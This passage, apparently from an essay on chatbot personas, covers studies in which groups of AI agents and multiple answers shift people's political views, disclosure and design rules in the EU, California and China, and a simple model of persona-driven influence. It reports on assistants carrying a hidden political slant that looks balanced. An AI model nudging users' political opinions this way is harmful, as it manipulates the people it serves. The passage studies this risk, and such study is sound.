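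In the most relevant study cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Song and colleagues (2025) had groups of AI agents discuss contested subjects, such as self-driving cars and violent video games, with people. The groups shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* recognises that several voices that lean the same way could increase the pressure to conform. The voices could lean the same way by accident, because one model would typically write all the personas' lines. If that model favours certain values, an employer persona's case, for example, may come out weaker than a cleaner persona's even though the screen looks balanced.

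Showing several answers without personas avoids some of that social pressure. Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people at a university either one GPT-4 answer to a question or ten side by side. They found no significant differences in trust or in how human the system seemed, but a study that small could have missed large effects. In interviews, some participants said that agreement between the answers made the model seem reliable, and one thought that varied answers were a sign of broad knowledge. Users could therefore take ten answers with the same political slant as confirmation of that view.

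A real difference in viewpoint might reduce influence here, and that doesn't require personas. The four links on the café owner's search page already provide one. To test this, researchers would need to compare such a page with several personas making the same arguments, which no study seems to have done.

### What the law requires

Current rules mostly concern identity or design. The table covers the main rule in each of three places.

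| Rule | Applies from | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Identity |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Identity, with some duties on design |
| China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services | 15 July 2026 | Design |

Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The rule aims to help people recognise AI and to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It does not apply where the use of AI is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. In the British experiment, the use of AI was obvious to practically everyone. Article 50 may still protect people from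 chatbots that pass for human, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that it will do little to reduce persuasion by chatbots that people already recognise as AI.

One proposal is to borrow from a different EU law, Regulation 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must also explain how they do so. This law comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent, but it doesn't govern chatbots.

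California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It also sets rules for conversations about suicide and requires operators to regularly remind children to take a break. These rules protect vulnerable users and don't address political slant.

China's measures go further in regulating how a service behaves, limiting what models can do and making providers liable for violations, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the measures. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins.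 Of the three, China's measures come closest to regulating a persona, but a rule against emotional dependence could leave a moderately friendly assistant such as Ada largely unchanged.

### Objections to a plainer assistant

If people apply the machine heuristic to chatbots, a plain interface may look more neutral than it is. Some participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* added phrases such as "some historians would argue" to make a reply sound less like somebody's opinion. If a designer changed Ada's "I'd lean towards a rise" to "many economists support a rise", the answer would have the same lean but look like a report of expert opinion. The café owner would also lose the first-person wording that might have made her ask for the other side.

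Warnings about bias might not replace the signal users lose when an assistant no longer seems like a speaker. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, warnings didn't help participants resist biased autocomplete. If that was because nobody seemed to be arguing with them, removing an assistant's persona could also make its slant harder to resist.

Users may also want a persona. In a first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 76% said they would prefer a more human-like AI to a less human-like one, compared with the AI they had just used. Many of the people who rewrote replies for *Dehumanizing Machines* found human-like text more natural and easier to deal with, although others called it "creepy" or worried about manipulation. A company that made its assistant terse could lose users to a warmer competitor with a stronger political slant.

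An assistant can, however, be warm without giving political opinions. Ada could stay friendly about the menu and sympathetic about the owner's debts, but answer political questions with evidence from several sides and no view of its own. This would keep much of what users like while removing the most openly partisan part of the persona. Any goodwill earned by the friendliness would remain, and nobody seems to have tested whether it carries over to the political answers.

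The most serious objection is that removing the persona leaves the assistant's political tilt in place. In the simple model of an assistant with a slight tilt, the average user moves 0.86 points if the persona makes each answer 20% more effective. Removing the persona reduces this to 0.72 points, while keeping the persona and halving the tilt reduces it to 0.43.

If the persona also doubles how often people ask Ada about politics, however, removing it would reduce influence slightly more than halving the tilt would. The average user would move 1.73 points with neither change, 0.72 without the persona, and 0.86 with half the tilt. No one has measured how many extra political questions people ask an assistant because they like its persona, so it isn't clear which case is more realistic.
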